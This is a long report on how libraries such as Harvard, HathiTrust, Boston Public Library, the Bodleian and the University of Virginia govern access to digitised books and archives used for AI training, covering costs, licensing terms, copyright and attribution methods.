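Libraries would own and govern the service, and no commercial partner could obtain exclusive rights or become indispensable to running it. Europeana is a candidate to operate it. The study does not settle which organisation would sign the contracts with libraries, and it warns that whoever holds those contracts and the files will gain practical control, regardless of the governing rules. Storing the books on Hugging Face, where many developers look for data, raises a similar question about control, because it would reach more users but make the libraries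 more dependent on a company.

The plan is cheap compared with licensing newspapers. A pilot with 50,000 books would cost about €75,000, and the full service, with up to three million volumes, would cost less than €1 million a year to run. Extracting the text again with better software would add a one-time cost of €241,000 to €2.4 million, though publicly funded European computing centres might do that work in exchange for access to the results. The yearly costs still need a lasting source of funding, a problem the British data trusts never solved. Open Future proposed finishing the pilot by the end of 2026 and publishing the first full datasets in mid-2027. It expected that difficulty getting the libraries to agree would be a greater risk to that schedule than the technology.

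Wilma van Wezenbeek, the KB's director general, hopes the project will let libraries help shape how AI tools work, including "whose values they carry". An unconditional release would give libraries only indirect influence. They could choose which books to contribute and document them well, but they could not make developers use the books, nor could they find out what a model had learned from them.

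## Harvard's open release and HathiTrust's restricted service

Harvard has already done much of what the European libraries hope to do together. In June 2025 it put the text of 983,004 public-domain books online for anyone willing to accept its terms. HathiTrust holds about 19 times as many volumes, including many still in copyright. In August 2026 it received a grant to build AI services on them, but only for noncommercial users. Both collections consist largely of Google's scans, so the differences between them come mostly from copyright and the stewards' decisions.

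### How Harvard prepared its books

The Institutional Data Initiative, a team at the Harvard Law School Library, helps libraries and other institutions publish their collections as data. Its first large dataset, Institutional Books 1.0, comes from scans of Harvard's books that Google began making in 2006. The team had to retrieve the files from a server that Google runs for its partner libraries.

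The server listed 1,075,899 volumes. Most were not ready to download, so Cargnelutti and colleagues had to request a conversion for each one and wait in a queue, which took at least 15 days. They recovered 1,004,977 encrypted packages, each with page images, machine-read text and catalogue data. The packages held 394 million pages in total. The team suspects that Google never scanned at least some of the other 70,922 volumes, and that their catalogue entries were uploaded in advance.

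**Duplicates.** The team compared the text of the volumes to label duplicates, but deleted none. A year later, it removed repeated pages within books for a revised version of the dataset, as Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*. When an operator scans the same page twice, the software usually reads the two images slightly differently, so a search for identical text misses the repeat. The team instead computed a 128-bit fingerprint for each page from the runs of nine characters on it, so that similar pages get similar fingerprints. The fingerprints of two unrelated pages should differ in about 64 bits. The team discarded a page as a repeat only if its fingerprint differed from that of another page in the same book by six bits or fewer, or if a chain of such close matches linked the two.

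**Text correction.** In 2025 the team published a cleaned version of about 850,000 books in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish alongside the raw text. The 2026 version extended the cleaning to all of the roughly 250 languages in the collection. The software rejoins words split by line breaks and removes page numbers and running headers, but it does not try to fix individual misread letters.

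Token counts give a rough measure of the improvement, because a garbled word breaks into more tokens than a correctly spelled one. On a 100-point score based on token counts, the English books rose from 90 to 97 with the first cleaning and gained less than one point from the second. Books outside the five main languages, which the first cleaning had skipped, rose from about 65 to 69.

The team looked up each volume in HathiTrust's rights database and released only those with no known copyright in the United States. Harvard's release therefore depended on years of checking by HathiTrust's reviewers. Missing scans probably explain most of the gap between the volumes Google listed and those Harvard released. Some of the released books may still be in copyright in other countries, and Harvard leaves users to check.

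The released books contain 242 billion tokens and date mostly from 1820 to 1920. More than a third of the volumes on Google's list date from 1880 to 1910, and that share may be higher because almost a third of the volumes have no usable date. The dataset's warning about harmful language covers the catalogue as well as the books, since cataloguers wrote some of the descriptions decades ago. Harvard also cautions users not to treat the collection as a balanced account of any subject.

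### The terms on the first release

Harvard published the dataset on Hugging Face on 12 June 2025. Anyone could download the catalogue data, but users who wanted the text had to give contact details and accept what Harvard called early-access terms. Cargnelutti and colleagues set out these terms on the dataset's page.

The terms allow only noncommercial use unless the initiative agrees otherwise. People who belong to a company, or who plan a commercial use such as training a model, must contact the initiative first. Users may not pass on any of the text, and they may publish what they make from it only if the result is very different from the original and could not replace it. Harvard gives evaluations, summary statistics and visualisations as examples, but does not say whether a trained model would qualify.

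Harvard also held back the page images, though it offered to share them "liberally" with researchers and libraries that wanted to review them. The images are valuable because newer software can extract better text from them, as it can from the European scans.

In a message to a mailing list of Wikipedia researchers, Greg Leppert, the initiative's director, described the terms as a "time-bounded" experiment. They were meant to favour open and noncommercial users while the initiative sought support from commercial ones and worked out how to pay for itself. Leppert wanted to eventually make the text and all the scans available "under a more traditional open model". Harvard does not appear to have replaced the terms on the original dataset yet.

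Harvard Library, a different part of the university, offers the same kind of material under a slightly different rule. It provides about a million public-domain books on request for nonprofit, educational and research uses, expressly including the training of language models. It also lists 6.4 million American court decisions that anyone may use without limits, so Harvard has been willing to give up all control over at least one large collection.

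Harvard and the makers of the Common Pile cleaned and checked their text in much the same way, and Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* identifies the terms of use as the most significant difference between the two datasets. Harvard defends restricting public-domain books on the grounds that a temporary restriction gives libraries some leverage over companies, which Leppert described as "establishing public-interest leverage in the AI ecosystem".

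So far that leverage is hard to see. Microsoft and OpenAI gave money to the initiative, and by August 2026 Meta and the trading firm Jane Street had also funded it. Lowry-Duda and colleagues describe all of this funding as unrestricted. Three of the four donors develop AI models, so they are the kind of user that must ask permission. A team that depends on a few donors has a reason to keep them happy, even if an unrestricted gift does not buy access. The terms do not oblige Harvard to publish commercial requests or its answers, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats donors' requests more favorably than a start-up's.

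Microsoft also had a legal reason to like the project. One of its lawyers, Burton Davis, said in infoDOCKET's *AI chatbots need more books to learn from* (2025) that it was "prudent" to start with public-domain text because that text was less controversial than copyrighted books.

### What developers did with the books

At least three published language models were trained on Harvard's text. TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913, and 97.7 percent of those tokens came from Harvard. A larger model, talkie-1930, was trained on a corpus of 260 billion tokens from before 1931 that includes the books. Its makers want to study how well language models predict events, and a model trained only on text from before 1931 cannot have memorized later events. K2-V2, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download, was trained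 on the books as long documents during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

These models are good evidence that the release was useful to people outside the largest companies. They also show how quickly the terms lose their effect. A company that would have to ask before taking the text can download K2-V2, which was trained on it. Some users do pass the terms on, and at least one derived dataset on Hugging Face requires people to accept Harvard's conditions again before they can open it.

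Early users told the team that they were all repeating the same cleaning work. Many were also using software designed for web pages, which often keeps only English and deletes any passage that occurs twice. Keeping only English would discard half of Harvard's collection, and deleting repeats would remove quotations from books. If fifty scholars quote the same passage of Cicero, the software might keep it in only one of their books.

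The 2026 version, called Enriched Text, adds labels so that developers can make these choices themselves. It contains 217 billion tokens in 1.39 billion paragraphs. The labels record each paragraph's language, show whether it also occurs elsewhere, and separate the main text from material such as title pages and indexes. About 9 percent of the paragraphs are duplicates. Of the longer duplicated Latin passages, 39 percent are in books written mainly in another language, which is consistent with scholars and lawyers quoting Latin sources.

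Another label records bits per byte, which measures how poorly a small modern language model predicts a paragraph. The typical score falls from about 2.5 for seventeenth-century books to 1.4 for the mid-nineteenth century and 1.0 for the mid-twentieth. Old spelling and vocabulary probably account for some of this, but older pages also produce more scanning errors, and the measure does not separate the two effects. A developer who deleted the highest-scoring paragraphs as garbled would therefore also lose some legible text from old books.

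Harvard can warn developers about this but cannot stop them. The labels that make it easy to keep Latin quotations also make it easy to discard everything that isn't in English.

The Institutional Data Initiative has also produced a paper and open-source software for extracting and captioning the pictures in digitised books.

### Boston Public Library's condition

When OpenAI first approached Boston Public Library, the staff's main condition was that anything they digitised would be for everyone. Jessica Chapel, who runs the library's digital services, told The Star that OpenAI wanted "massive amounts of training data" and the library wanted massive amounts of digital objects, so their interests happened to align.

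This condition is close to the opposite of gatekeeping, because the library limited what a funder could get in return so that it would not have to restrict other users. Like Google's early partners, Boston needed help paying for scanning, but the company it dealt with did not ask to control the results, or at least did not insist on it.

The project began with historic government documents. KPBS (2025) reported a plan to digitise 5,000 of them by the end of that year. Staff had to feed every item through a scanner by hand, at 300 to 400 pages an hour. Boston Public Library presented its work with the Harvard initiative as a way to improve its catalogue, expand public access and make AI training more transparent.

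Their first joint dataset came from newspapers. Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released* announced it in September 2026. It contains 16.3 billion tokens from 1,473,635 scanned pages dated 1795 to 1930. Boston Public Library describes the dataset, code and documentation as openly available. Most of the text is in English, but some papers are in Yiddish, German, Swedish and French.

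Old newspapers are difficult for software to read because of their narrow columns and decorative type. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) first used 1,020 pages that people had marked or checked to train a small model to draw a box around each article, advertisement or picture. On test pages, 93 percent of the model's boxes were correct, and it found 91 percent of the boxes it should have found. Two other programs then read the text inside each box separately.

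One of these programs is a conventional text reader, and the other is an AI model that can infer missing letters from context. Where the conventional program read a damaged advertisement as "TOR \GE Ste age Revs", the model recovered the words "STORAGE Storage-Rooms". This inference can also produce words that the newspaper never printed. The dataset includes both readings, so users can compare them.

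Cargnelutti and colleagues estimate that processing the whole collection on rented computers would cost about $25,000, or less than two cents a page. Using a leading commercial model would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000. A city library could plausibly afford the lower price without a technology company's help. Scanning is still a bottleneck, though, because Boston has tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitised only about three million.

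The library's own readers should benefit too. Once staff add the new data to the website, someone looking for an ancestor's death notice will be able to find it directly instead of browsing a whole issue.

### From a commons to the Public Interest Corpus

HathiTrust's plan descends from several proposals for a shared collection of books for AI, including an early one by Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) then set out two ways to build such a collection. Its organisers could use only public-domain and openly licensed books, or rely on exceptions to copyright to include newer books as well. Open Future, which helped to write the paper, argued that a commons would reduce the advantage of large companies with private data and would need deliberate collective management.

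Harvard chose public-domain books, but Dan Cohen, who heads Northeastern University's library, and Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance wanted to include newer books too. Their 2024 essay led to a planning grant from the Mellon Foundation, and they launched the Public Interest Corpus that December. Over the next year they consulted researchers, librarians, authors, publishers and technologists, and held workshops in Boston, New York and Oakland.

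The project's aims narrowed during planning. The first principle in Authors Alliance's *Releasing The Public Interest Corpus Principles and Goals* promises fair access for small, medium and large organisations. But Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus Update* (2025) reports that at the last workshop the team recommended serving mainly academic users, arguing that researchers were falling further behind companies in access to books.

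The final report, *The Public Interest Corpus: A Framework for Implementation*, came out in April 2026. According to Authors Alliance's summary, its plan would give academic and nonprofit researchers bulk access, so that their software could process large numbers of books. Students and the public would get tools for finding books.

*A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2026) describes a use between these two, in which someone works with ten to a thousand books for a course or thesis. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model call on outside databases, would make this possible. A student could ask a chatbot about a hundred books on the Erie Canal, and the chatbot would look up passages in the library's collection. Because this is retrieval rather than training, the library could still withdraw a book afterwards.

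The legal plan explains some of the limits on users. The two 2025 rulings that treated AI training as fair use, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, were encouraging, but another court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied a rival's legal research material to train a competing product. Authors Alliance therefore recommends keeping to noncommercial research, where the case for fair use is strongest. It also advises extra care with later commercial uses of the results and with verifying the identity of independent researchers.

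The report recommends a secure computer system that verifies users and discourages infringement, and says the service should encourage researchers to credit the books they use. Each research institution would sign a data-sharing agreement, which workshop participants saw would be hard to write. Other scientists need the data to check a published result, but the agreement might have to forbid sharing books still in copyright. It would also have to cover cases where a university trains a model on the books and a company then wants to use the model.

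Workshop participants wanted different kinds of organisations to have an equal chance to guide the project, with some people governing and others advising, but they did not settle who would have which role. The project's advisory board, as Authors Alliance lists it, consisted mainly of librarians and academics, with one novelist and no publisher.

The report suggested that an existing organisation act as host and named HathiTrust as a natural candidate. HathiTrust's director, Mike Furlough, sat on the advisory board, but the recommendation was still sensible because few other library-run organisations have both the books and the computers to process them.

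The planners expected the service to need four or five years of start-up money from several sources, which might include governments, foundations and commercial partners. After that, members' contributions would pay for most of its costs. Any commercial partnership would have to fit the project's principles.

### The Transparent Books grant

On 27 August 2026 HathiTrust announced a five-year, $5 million grant from the Mellon Foundation to start a project called Transparent Books, with Northeastern University Library and Authors Alliance as partners. Cohen (2026), in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books*, says HathiTrust is the best base for the project because of its network of member libraries, its collection and its technical systems.

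*Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* (Vautour, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which sets out four tasks. The partners will use AI to improve HathiTrust's catalogue, text and search tools. They will supply text and images at scale for academic and noncommercial purposes, including creating "specialized language models". They will write shared principles on matters such as law, accountability and environmental impact. They will also find a way to keep the services running after the grant ends.

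The five-year grant averages $1 million a year for three organisations, or about 26 cents in total for each of HathiTrust's 19 million volumes. Norway's library pays several times as much each year for newspaper text alone. HathiTrust's budget leaves little room for licence fees, so the plan depends heavily on fair use for books still in copyright. These make up about two thirds of the collection if the 6.6 million volumes open to computational research at the University of Pennsylvania are close to the full public-domain total.

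HathiTrust already lets researchers download public-domain text in bulk. Its *Requesting and Using Research Datasets* requires them to get approval and use the text for noncommercial research. For Google's scans, they also need the signed agreement with Google. The restricted service would mainly add a way to train models on newer books, a task the existing research centre is not suited to. The announcement does not explain how staff would check a finished model for memorised text before a researcher took it away.

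The announcement includes a promise to consider the interests of authors and publishers. Authors Alliance will bring both groups together with researchers to discuss the design, but authors and publishers have no vote in electing HathiTrust's board.

### Whom each steward can turn away

The two designs treat the same person quite differently.

| | Harvard's dataset | HathiTrust's services |
|---|---|---|
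| Collection | 983,004 public-domain volumes | 19 million volumes, many in copyright |
| University researcher | Accepts the terms and downloads the text | Applies for approval, and needs an agreement with Google for its scans |
| Company | Must ask first | No access for commercial use |
| General reader | Can download data files for noncommercial use | Will get AI-assisted search |
| What the steward keeps back | Page images, except for reviewers | Bulk text of in-copyright books, under current rules |

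Harvard's release and HathiTrust's service both work badly for small companies. They have to ask Harvard for permission and wait for an answer. HathiTrust offers them nothing for commercial work, even though small companies are less able than Google or Meta to buy and scan their own books. A researcher with no university affiliation can start on Harvard's text within minutes, but may struggle to prove to HathiTrust that the work is genuine research.

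HathiTrust's refusals also matter less where its collection overlaps with Harvard's. Harvard's dataset links to the matching volumes on HathiTrust's website. If HathiTrust turned down a company that wanted an 1885 history of Massachusetts, the company could ask Harvard for the text. HathiTrust's decisions matter more for books that no other library has released and that are too rare to buy and scan.

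Harvard can still decline a commercial request, withhold its page images and decide whether to publish more books as their copyrights expire. It can also change the terms, and anyone who uses the dataset after that must accept the new version. But the early-access terms, unlike Serpentine's licence for the choir recordings, do not require users to delete existing copies.

HathiTrust has kept more power than Harvard to refuse access, because it can judge each applicant before handing anything over, and a secure system would let it cut off a user who broke the rules. But it would find it harder to grant access to companies. Even if its member libraries voted to admit them, HathiTrust would need Google's consent for many of the old books and would have to rely on a much riskier fair use argument for the new ones.

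## The Bodleian Libraries and OpenAI

The Bodleian Libraries, the University of Oxford's library system, have supplied scans of old works to a commercial AI developer, which HathiTrust cannot easily do. OpenAI has funded a digitisation project there since February 2025. In September 2026 the Guardian reported, based on internal documents, that the scans had gone into OpenAI's training data. Oxford's announcement of the project eighteen months earlier had not explicitly mentioned this use.

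### What Oxford told the public

Oxford announced a five-year collaboration with OpenAI on 4 March 2025. According to the Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*, the university would receive research grants and access to OpenAI's latest models, and 3,000 academics and staff would get ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. In a pilot project, the library would scan public-domain works that were not yet online, including 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884, so that students and researchers anywhere could search them.

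The money came through NextGenAI, a consortium of OpenAI and 15 research institutions. Fortune reported that OpenAI donated $50 million to the group, and that the Bodleian's part was to digitise rare texts and use AI to help transcribe them.

The Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* describes how the library studied ways to scan its roughly 14 million printed items faster. Its photographers tried new equipment in their Oxford studio, and the team set up a smaller studio at the library's warehouse in Swindon, which stores more than 10 million items. Staff compared conventional text-recognition software with newer AI models, including those in ChatGPT, on printed theses and handwritten catalogue cards. They also tested whether AI could turn the cards into usable catalogue records, and specialist librarians checked the results.

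The project also included an audit of the shelves, in which librarians at 23 sites helped work out how many items the library could scan in bulk. They excluded very old books, which experts must handle more slowly, and modern books still in copyright. The audit should help the library plan, but an AI developer could also use it to see how much more text the Bodleian could supply.

None of the project's published research questions concerned training a model. Oxford described the project the same way in later publicity. When it advertised the Bodleian Libraries' *Digitisation and AI*, an online event in November 2025, it named OpenAI as the funder and promised early findings on catalogue records, the audit and AI in other libraries.

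The University of Oxford's *GenAI FAQs for students*, updated in September 2026, still described the pilot as a way to digitise out-of-copyright works and explore what generative AI could do for the library. On the same page, Oxford assured students and staff that OpenAI would not train its models on what they typed into their university accounts. So Oxford knew that people cared about training, and addressed it for their own conversations.

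### What the internal documents revealed

The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026) relays the Guardian's report. One document stated that the Bodleian material "has been used to populate the OpenAI training set".

That sentence does not identify a model or a stage of training, or show whether OpenAI used the page images, the text or both. The difference could matter because handwritten cards paired with checked transcriptions would help a model learn to read handwriting, while the text of the dissertations would mostly add old scholarship to its pretraining data. The document also described the material as "digitised by OpenAI", though the library's own team photographed the dissertations.

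An OpenAI spokesperson said that training on old texts helps models preserve historical knowledge. The spokesperson added that the technology should reflect different cultures, histories and perspectives because more than a billion people use it. The dissertations are an odd choice for that purpose, because they come from European and American universities and record the views of a small educated group. The spokesperson's reasoning would suit a much larger programme better than this pilot.

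Oxford disputed the claim that it had hidden the training from its staff and the public. According to its spokesperson, the material is modest in scale and out of copyright, and OpenAI's use of it is not exclusive. The spokesperson said the libraries had kept the right to make the scans available themselves and would begin publishing them openly online in the next few months, as they do with the results of other digitisation partnerships.

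The disclosure nonetheless caused concern among staff. Members of the governance committee were among those worried that working with OpenAI could damage the library's reputation. Reputation matters to a library because it depends on people trusting it with their papers.

Oxford may well have told some staff about the training, and somebody at the university had written it down. The public had much less information. Someone who read the announcement, project page, event notice and FAQ would have learned that OpenAI was paying, but could reasonably have taken the company for a donor that wanted its software tested.

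### Testing Oxford's reply

The figures support Oxford's description of the project as modest. The library says its team captured around 125,000 images of the dissertations and created another 429,000 files from catalogue cards. If the images cover all 3,500 dissertations, there are about 36 per dissertation. DoNews' *牛津大学允许OpenAI用博德利图书馆典籍训练AI模型*, an automatically generated Chinese news item, misreports the images as 125,000 dissertations. It also mentions 10,000 sixteenth-century ballads, a detail that needs a better source.

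Harvard's scans average roughly 630 tokens a page. At that rate, and with one page per image, the dissertations would contain about 80 million tokens, or 1/400,000 as many as the corpus Meta reported for its model in 2025.

The library also reports scanning thousands of books at Swindon as part of the same project, but it is unclear whether OpenAI received the scans. Just 2,000 books of the average length in Harvard's collection would have about 780,000 pages, six times the number of dissertation images. The books would still make up a tiny share of a large corpus.

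The claim about copyright is plausible but harder to check, because the library has described the dissertations in two ways. The announcement dated them from 1498 to 1884, which would put them safely in the public domain. The project page describes doctoral theses from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. British copyright normally lasts 70 years after the author's death, so a 1905 thesis by someone who died in 1960 would be protected until the end of 2030. Oxford may own theses from all these periods and have scanned only the older ones. Readers will be able to check the dates once it publishes the scans.

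Oxford seems to have got much better terms on exclusivity than Google's early partners, because it can publish its new scans for everyone, including OpenAI's competitors. Boston Public Library had insisted on a similar condition when OpenAI first approached it.

But OpenAI got the Oxford material first. When the Guardian's report appeared, the project was 19 months old and open publication had not begun. A late start on 3,500 dissertations probably hurt few rivals, but if Oxford used the same arrangement for a million books, a delay of a year or two could be worth a lot to the company that received them first.

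Oxford does not appear to have published its contract with OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the permission to train covers anything the library scans during the rest of the five years, whether OpenAI must ever delete its copies, or whether it has to report which models it trains on the material. These terms matter more than the size of the pilot, because the pilot was meant to find out how to scan far more.

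The deal left the library with new equipment, tested procedures and a better idea of what it could scan. The library destroyed no books in the process, unlike some companies that buy second-hand copies to scan. It planned to publish its findings in early 2026, with a report on each of the project's five parts. In September the university still stated in its FAQ that the findings "will be published", though that entry may have been out of date.

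### A policy that came after the deal

The library adopted an AI policy on 29 September 2026, three days after The News International's article, but staff had been working on it for some time. *AI And Open Collections*, a short talk about that work, describes how they first surveyed the policies of other libraries, museums and publishers to see which questions nobody had answered. They wanted to describe "positively" how they wished others to use their collections. Oxford SU, the students' union, later advertised a workshop where students could question the library about the policy.

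The Bodleian Libraries' policy (2026) has eight principles. It covers partnerships and the reuse of collections as well as the library's own use of AI, so it would apply to a deal like the one with OpenAI. Five of the principles are directly relevant to that deal.

- **Trustworthy.** The library promises "clear information" about how it allows others to use its collections and catalogue data. An announcement that left out training would be hard to reconcile with this.
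- **Open.** The library commits itself to legitimate access and reuse, but it may impose contractual or technical limits to manage the risks of automated extraction. Publishing the scans for everyone fits this principle well. Giving one company the files many months earlier fits less comfortably.
- **Ethical.** Staff must consider the origin and responsible use of data, and the ethical and reputational effects of working with AI companies. The governance committee's worry falls squarely under this heading.
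- **Proportionate.** The library will carry out "appropriate due diligence" on significant AI partnerships and consider how much it depends on outside providers.
- **Accountable.** The library will assign responsibility for significant AI projects "at an appropriate level", and accepts that it may share accountability with partners and the rest of the university.

Dependence is an issue at Oxford because OpenAI funds the library's scanning and some of the university's research, receives the scans, and sells the university software. In the summer term of 2025, after a pilot, a university committee chose ChatGPT Edu for all students and staff. It judged that the offer available through the OpenAI collaboration was the best value. The committee included the Head of Gardens, Libraries and Museums. Richard Ovenden, the head of the Bodleian, held that post when Oxford announced the collaboration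 in March 2025.

A library's head can properly sit on such a committee, and Oxford has since made Google's and Microsoft's tools available too. But unlike a small city library, a university library that wanted to refuse OpenAI something or complain about a breach would have to consider the university's other dealings with the company.

The policy sets out principles rather than procedures, which leaves most of the hard decisions for later. Much depends on how "significant", "appropriate" and "proportionate" are interpreted. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether a pilot with 125,000 images is significant enough to need due diligence. It probably isn't if significance is judged by the number of pages, but it probably is if the partner and the length of the agreement are what count.

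The five principles also leave open whether a company may train a general-purpose model on the collections, and whether permission to scan a book includes permission to train on it. The promise of clear information has no deadline, and a vague sentence about "AI research" might satisfy it. A rule requiring the library to publish the permitted uses before delivering any files would have prevented the dispute over the OpenAI scans, with little burden on either side.

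Some of these gaps may close. The Bodleian Libraries' *Our policies* links to hypothetical use cases that the library published on 1 October 2026 to show how staff might apply the principles. The library will also review the policy every year. The continuing partnership with OpenAI would test the policy more than any hypothetical case.

### BodleianLLM

While OpenAI was training on the library's scans, Oxford researchers were planning their own model. The Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes a twelve-month project that began in September 2026 under Glenn Roe, a humanities professor. The university's John Fell Fund is paying for it. The small team includes a research software engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and Megan Gooch, head of the library's Centre for Digital Scholarship.

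The team wants to assemble and document a training corpus from the collections Oxford has digitised over several decades, then train a model on the university's own computers. It will also write tests for humanities skills that standard tests of language models tend to neglect, such as transcribing manuscripts, recognising the names of people and places in historical documents, and comparing literature across languages.

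Roe's team objects that companies now decide what models learn and how people judge them, with little regard for scholarship. It promises to publish the model, code, data and tests so that other institutions can repeat the work with their own collections. Anyone could then check which Oxford texts went into the model and trace a bad transcription to its source, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for the dissertations.

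The promise to publish everything will be hard to keep. The team values Oxford's texts because generations of scholars have edited and checked them, but a modern editor's introduction and notes can be under copyright even when the original work is not. Oxford was also one of Google's first five library partners, and there may be limits on sharing any scans from that project.

Choosing a starting point is also difficult. Roe's team, like the Mímir researchers, would probably get a more capable model by adapting an existing one than by training from scratch, but it may be unable to publish the original developer's training data. Training from scratch would keep the whole record open, but a model trained only on Oxford's collections would have far less text to learn from than a commercial one.

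The team describes the year's work as preparation for larger grant applications, so a modest model with good documentation would be a reasonable result. The tests may be more useful than the model, because scholars could also run them on commercial systems, including OpenAI's. If the team releases its corpus without conditions, OpenAI will be able to download it.

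## The University of Virginia's rules for archives and the case against them

Leo Lo, who runs the University of Virginia's library, spoke at the university in January 2026, months before the Guardian's report. Minturn reports in *Protecting what remains* that Lo used Oxford's partnership with OpenAI as an example of how AI companies obtain training data. Lo granted that such partnerships open up hidden material, and that the work would "take forever" without the companies' money. But Lo thought these benefits didn't justify the partnerships, because nobody can remove a collection from a model afterward.

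Lo and the library's special collections staff had written a policy for answering such offers. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, the policy's main critic, called it the most detailed statement of the gatekeeping approach he had found.

### The core rule and what it covers

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) summarizes its policy as "No access without control." It says an archive should refuse to supply material for "irreversible models", meaning models from which nobody can remove a source after training, unless two conditions hold. The developer must show in practice which archival items lie behind the model's outputs, and the archive must have an enforceable contractual right to stop further use.

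Lo groups the reasons under three "pillars". The first is provenance and attribution: "If the AI cannot cite its source, it cannot use the ..." The second is responsibility to donors and communities. An archive must keep the promises in its deeds of gift (the contracts under which people hand over their papers) and should decline a use when it is unsure what it promised. The third is institutional control, which includes a "Right to Stop". An archive that withdraws permission can order a company to stop taking in its material and demand that the company destroy the model.

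That right is limited in practice. Lo accepts that no developer is likely to destroy a large commercial model that draws on many sources. In those cases the archive could only end new uses and have its material removed from search indexes, which is close to what Norway's newspaper publishers obtained. An archive could realistically demand destruction only of a narrow model, one trained wholly or mainly on its own collections.

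The protocol applies to material that an archive owns, including uncatalogued boxes, and to the descriptions that archivists write. It does not cover ordinary circulating books, items on deposit or text licensed from publishers. Public-domain material is also exempt, but only if no donor agreement, community practice or ethical restriction governs it. For example, a letter by a woman who died in 1900 is out of copyright, but the protocol still applies if her grandson donated it under a deed that limits its use.

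Hansen welcomes the exemption but sees no principle behind it. The protocol isn't mainly about copyright, so it is unclear why copyright's expiry should matter. The exemption's condition partly answers this, because it makes promises to donors and communities decisive. But it doesn't explain why an archive should need control over a copyrighted letter that carries no such promise.

### Why training is hard to undo

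A developer that trains a model on a letter and then on other documents adjusts the same weights each time, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so no group of weights corresponds to the letter alone. Subtracting the letter's original adjustment would not produce the model that would have existed without the letter, because every later adjustment would have been different too.

The developer could delete the letter and retrain the model from the beginning. This works, but it repeats weeks or months of computation, and other people may have downloaded the old model. Machine unlearning, which takes less computation, trains a finished model to stop producing certain material. But a model that no longer quotes the letter may still show its influence elsewhere, and Lo notes that inspecting a model usually cannot prove that removal is complete.

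Training is irreversible mainly for the archive. A company can always delete a model, but an archive that supplied a tiny part of the corpus has no practical way to make it do so.

Retrieval avoids this problem, since deleting the letter from the database keeps it out of future answers. The archive still needs a contract, because a company that runs the system could save the passages it retrieves and train on them later. Training and retrieval are also harder to separate than the policy suggests. *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (Lo, 2026) restricts "embedding at scale" by default along with training, but many retrieval systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, to find passages.

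### What attribution methods can estimate

If researchers could trace a model's answer to the training documents behind it, a trained model might pass Lo's provenance test. TracIn, one of several methods of training-data attribution, estimates a document's influence on an answer using copies of the model that the developer saved during training. For each copy, a researcher calculates how each of the model's weights would have to change to make the answer more likely, and how training on the document would change them. If the two sets of changes agree, training on the document made the answer more likely.

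Take a model with only two weights. To make the answer more likely, the first weight should move by 3 and the second by 1. Training on letter A would move them by 2 and −1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives (3 × 2) + (1 × −1) = 5, so letter A favoured the answer. Letter B would move them by −1 and 2, which gives −1, so it worked slightly against the answer. The researcher multiplies each result by the size of the training steps at that point, then adds up the results for all the saved copies:

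influence = Σₖ ηₖ × (gₖ(document) · gₖ(answer))

Here k numbers the saved copies, ηₖ is the step size, and gₖ is the list of movements.

A real model has billions of weights, and a full search would repeat the calculation for every document in the corpus. Researchers therefore take shortcuts that make the estimate rougher. They also need the saved copies and the training documents, which commercial developers rarely share, so an archive would have to rely on the company it was trying to check.

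Even an exact score would not be a citation, because it would measure a record's influence on the model's weights, while an archivist wants to know which record supports a statement. A letter about a flood might score highly because the answer resembles its style, and if twenty newspapers reported the same flood, each would get only part of the credit.

Both sides agree that attribution methods yield "probabilistic approximations". Hansen used the phrase in March 2026, and Lo (2026) used it a month later in *Memory Without Origin*. Hansen suspects that the obstacle may be permanent, while Lo would revise the protocol if better methods arrived. Lo also points out that a developer can already take the simpler step of logging the items used in training. A log cannot explain any particular answer, but it proves that the company used the collection.

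### One offer of free digitisation

According to Lo, companies usually offer to pay for digitisation and, depending on the deal, want the data for training in return. beSpacific's *Archiving with AI* quotes this description from Library Journal. Suppose a company offers to digitise and transcribe 400 cassettes of interviews with retired textile workers, recorded around 1980. It will do this for free if it may train its general-purpose models on them. The deeds of gift don't mention AI.

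Under Lo's toolkit, the archivist who receives the offer should send it straight to the head of the institution and its lawyers. The company fills in a form describing the material, the intended outputs and where the processing will happen. A reviewer then has five questions to answer:

- Will the material go to a server that the archive does not control?
- Do the company's terms let it train on the material or learn from it?
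- Will the material become part of a model that the archive cannot delete?
- Will it be technically impossible to remove the material afterwards?
- Could anyone pass on a model or dataset that contains it?

A request counts as a training request if any answer is "yes" or "unknown", and this offer has five such answers. The reviewer next checks rights and ethics. If a deed doesn't mention AI, the archive's default restrictions apply. If a deed allows "any educational purpose", lawyers should review it before anyone treats it as permission to train. If the interviews contain Indigenous knowledge, or the community they come from has another claim to be consulted, nothing should go ahead until that consultation is finished.

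On the training path, the reviewer now applies the core rule. The company could agree to leave the interviews out of future models, which would give the archive some control. But the company cannot show which interview a chatbot's remark about mill work came from, so the default answer is no. The toolkit includes a polite refusal letter that invites a revised proposal.

The rules are somewhat confused here. The toolkit lists minimum terms for large models with many sources, including documentation, shared benefits and no new training after notice. A developer could meet all of those terms, but they apply only after the model passes the provenance test, which no such model can do at present. The protocol does allow exceptional approvals if the archive records its reasons, and a determined library director could use that route.

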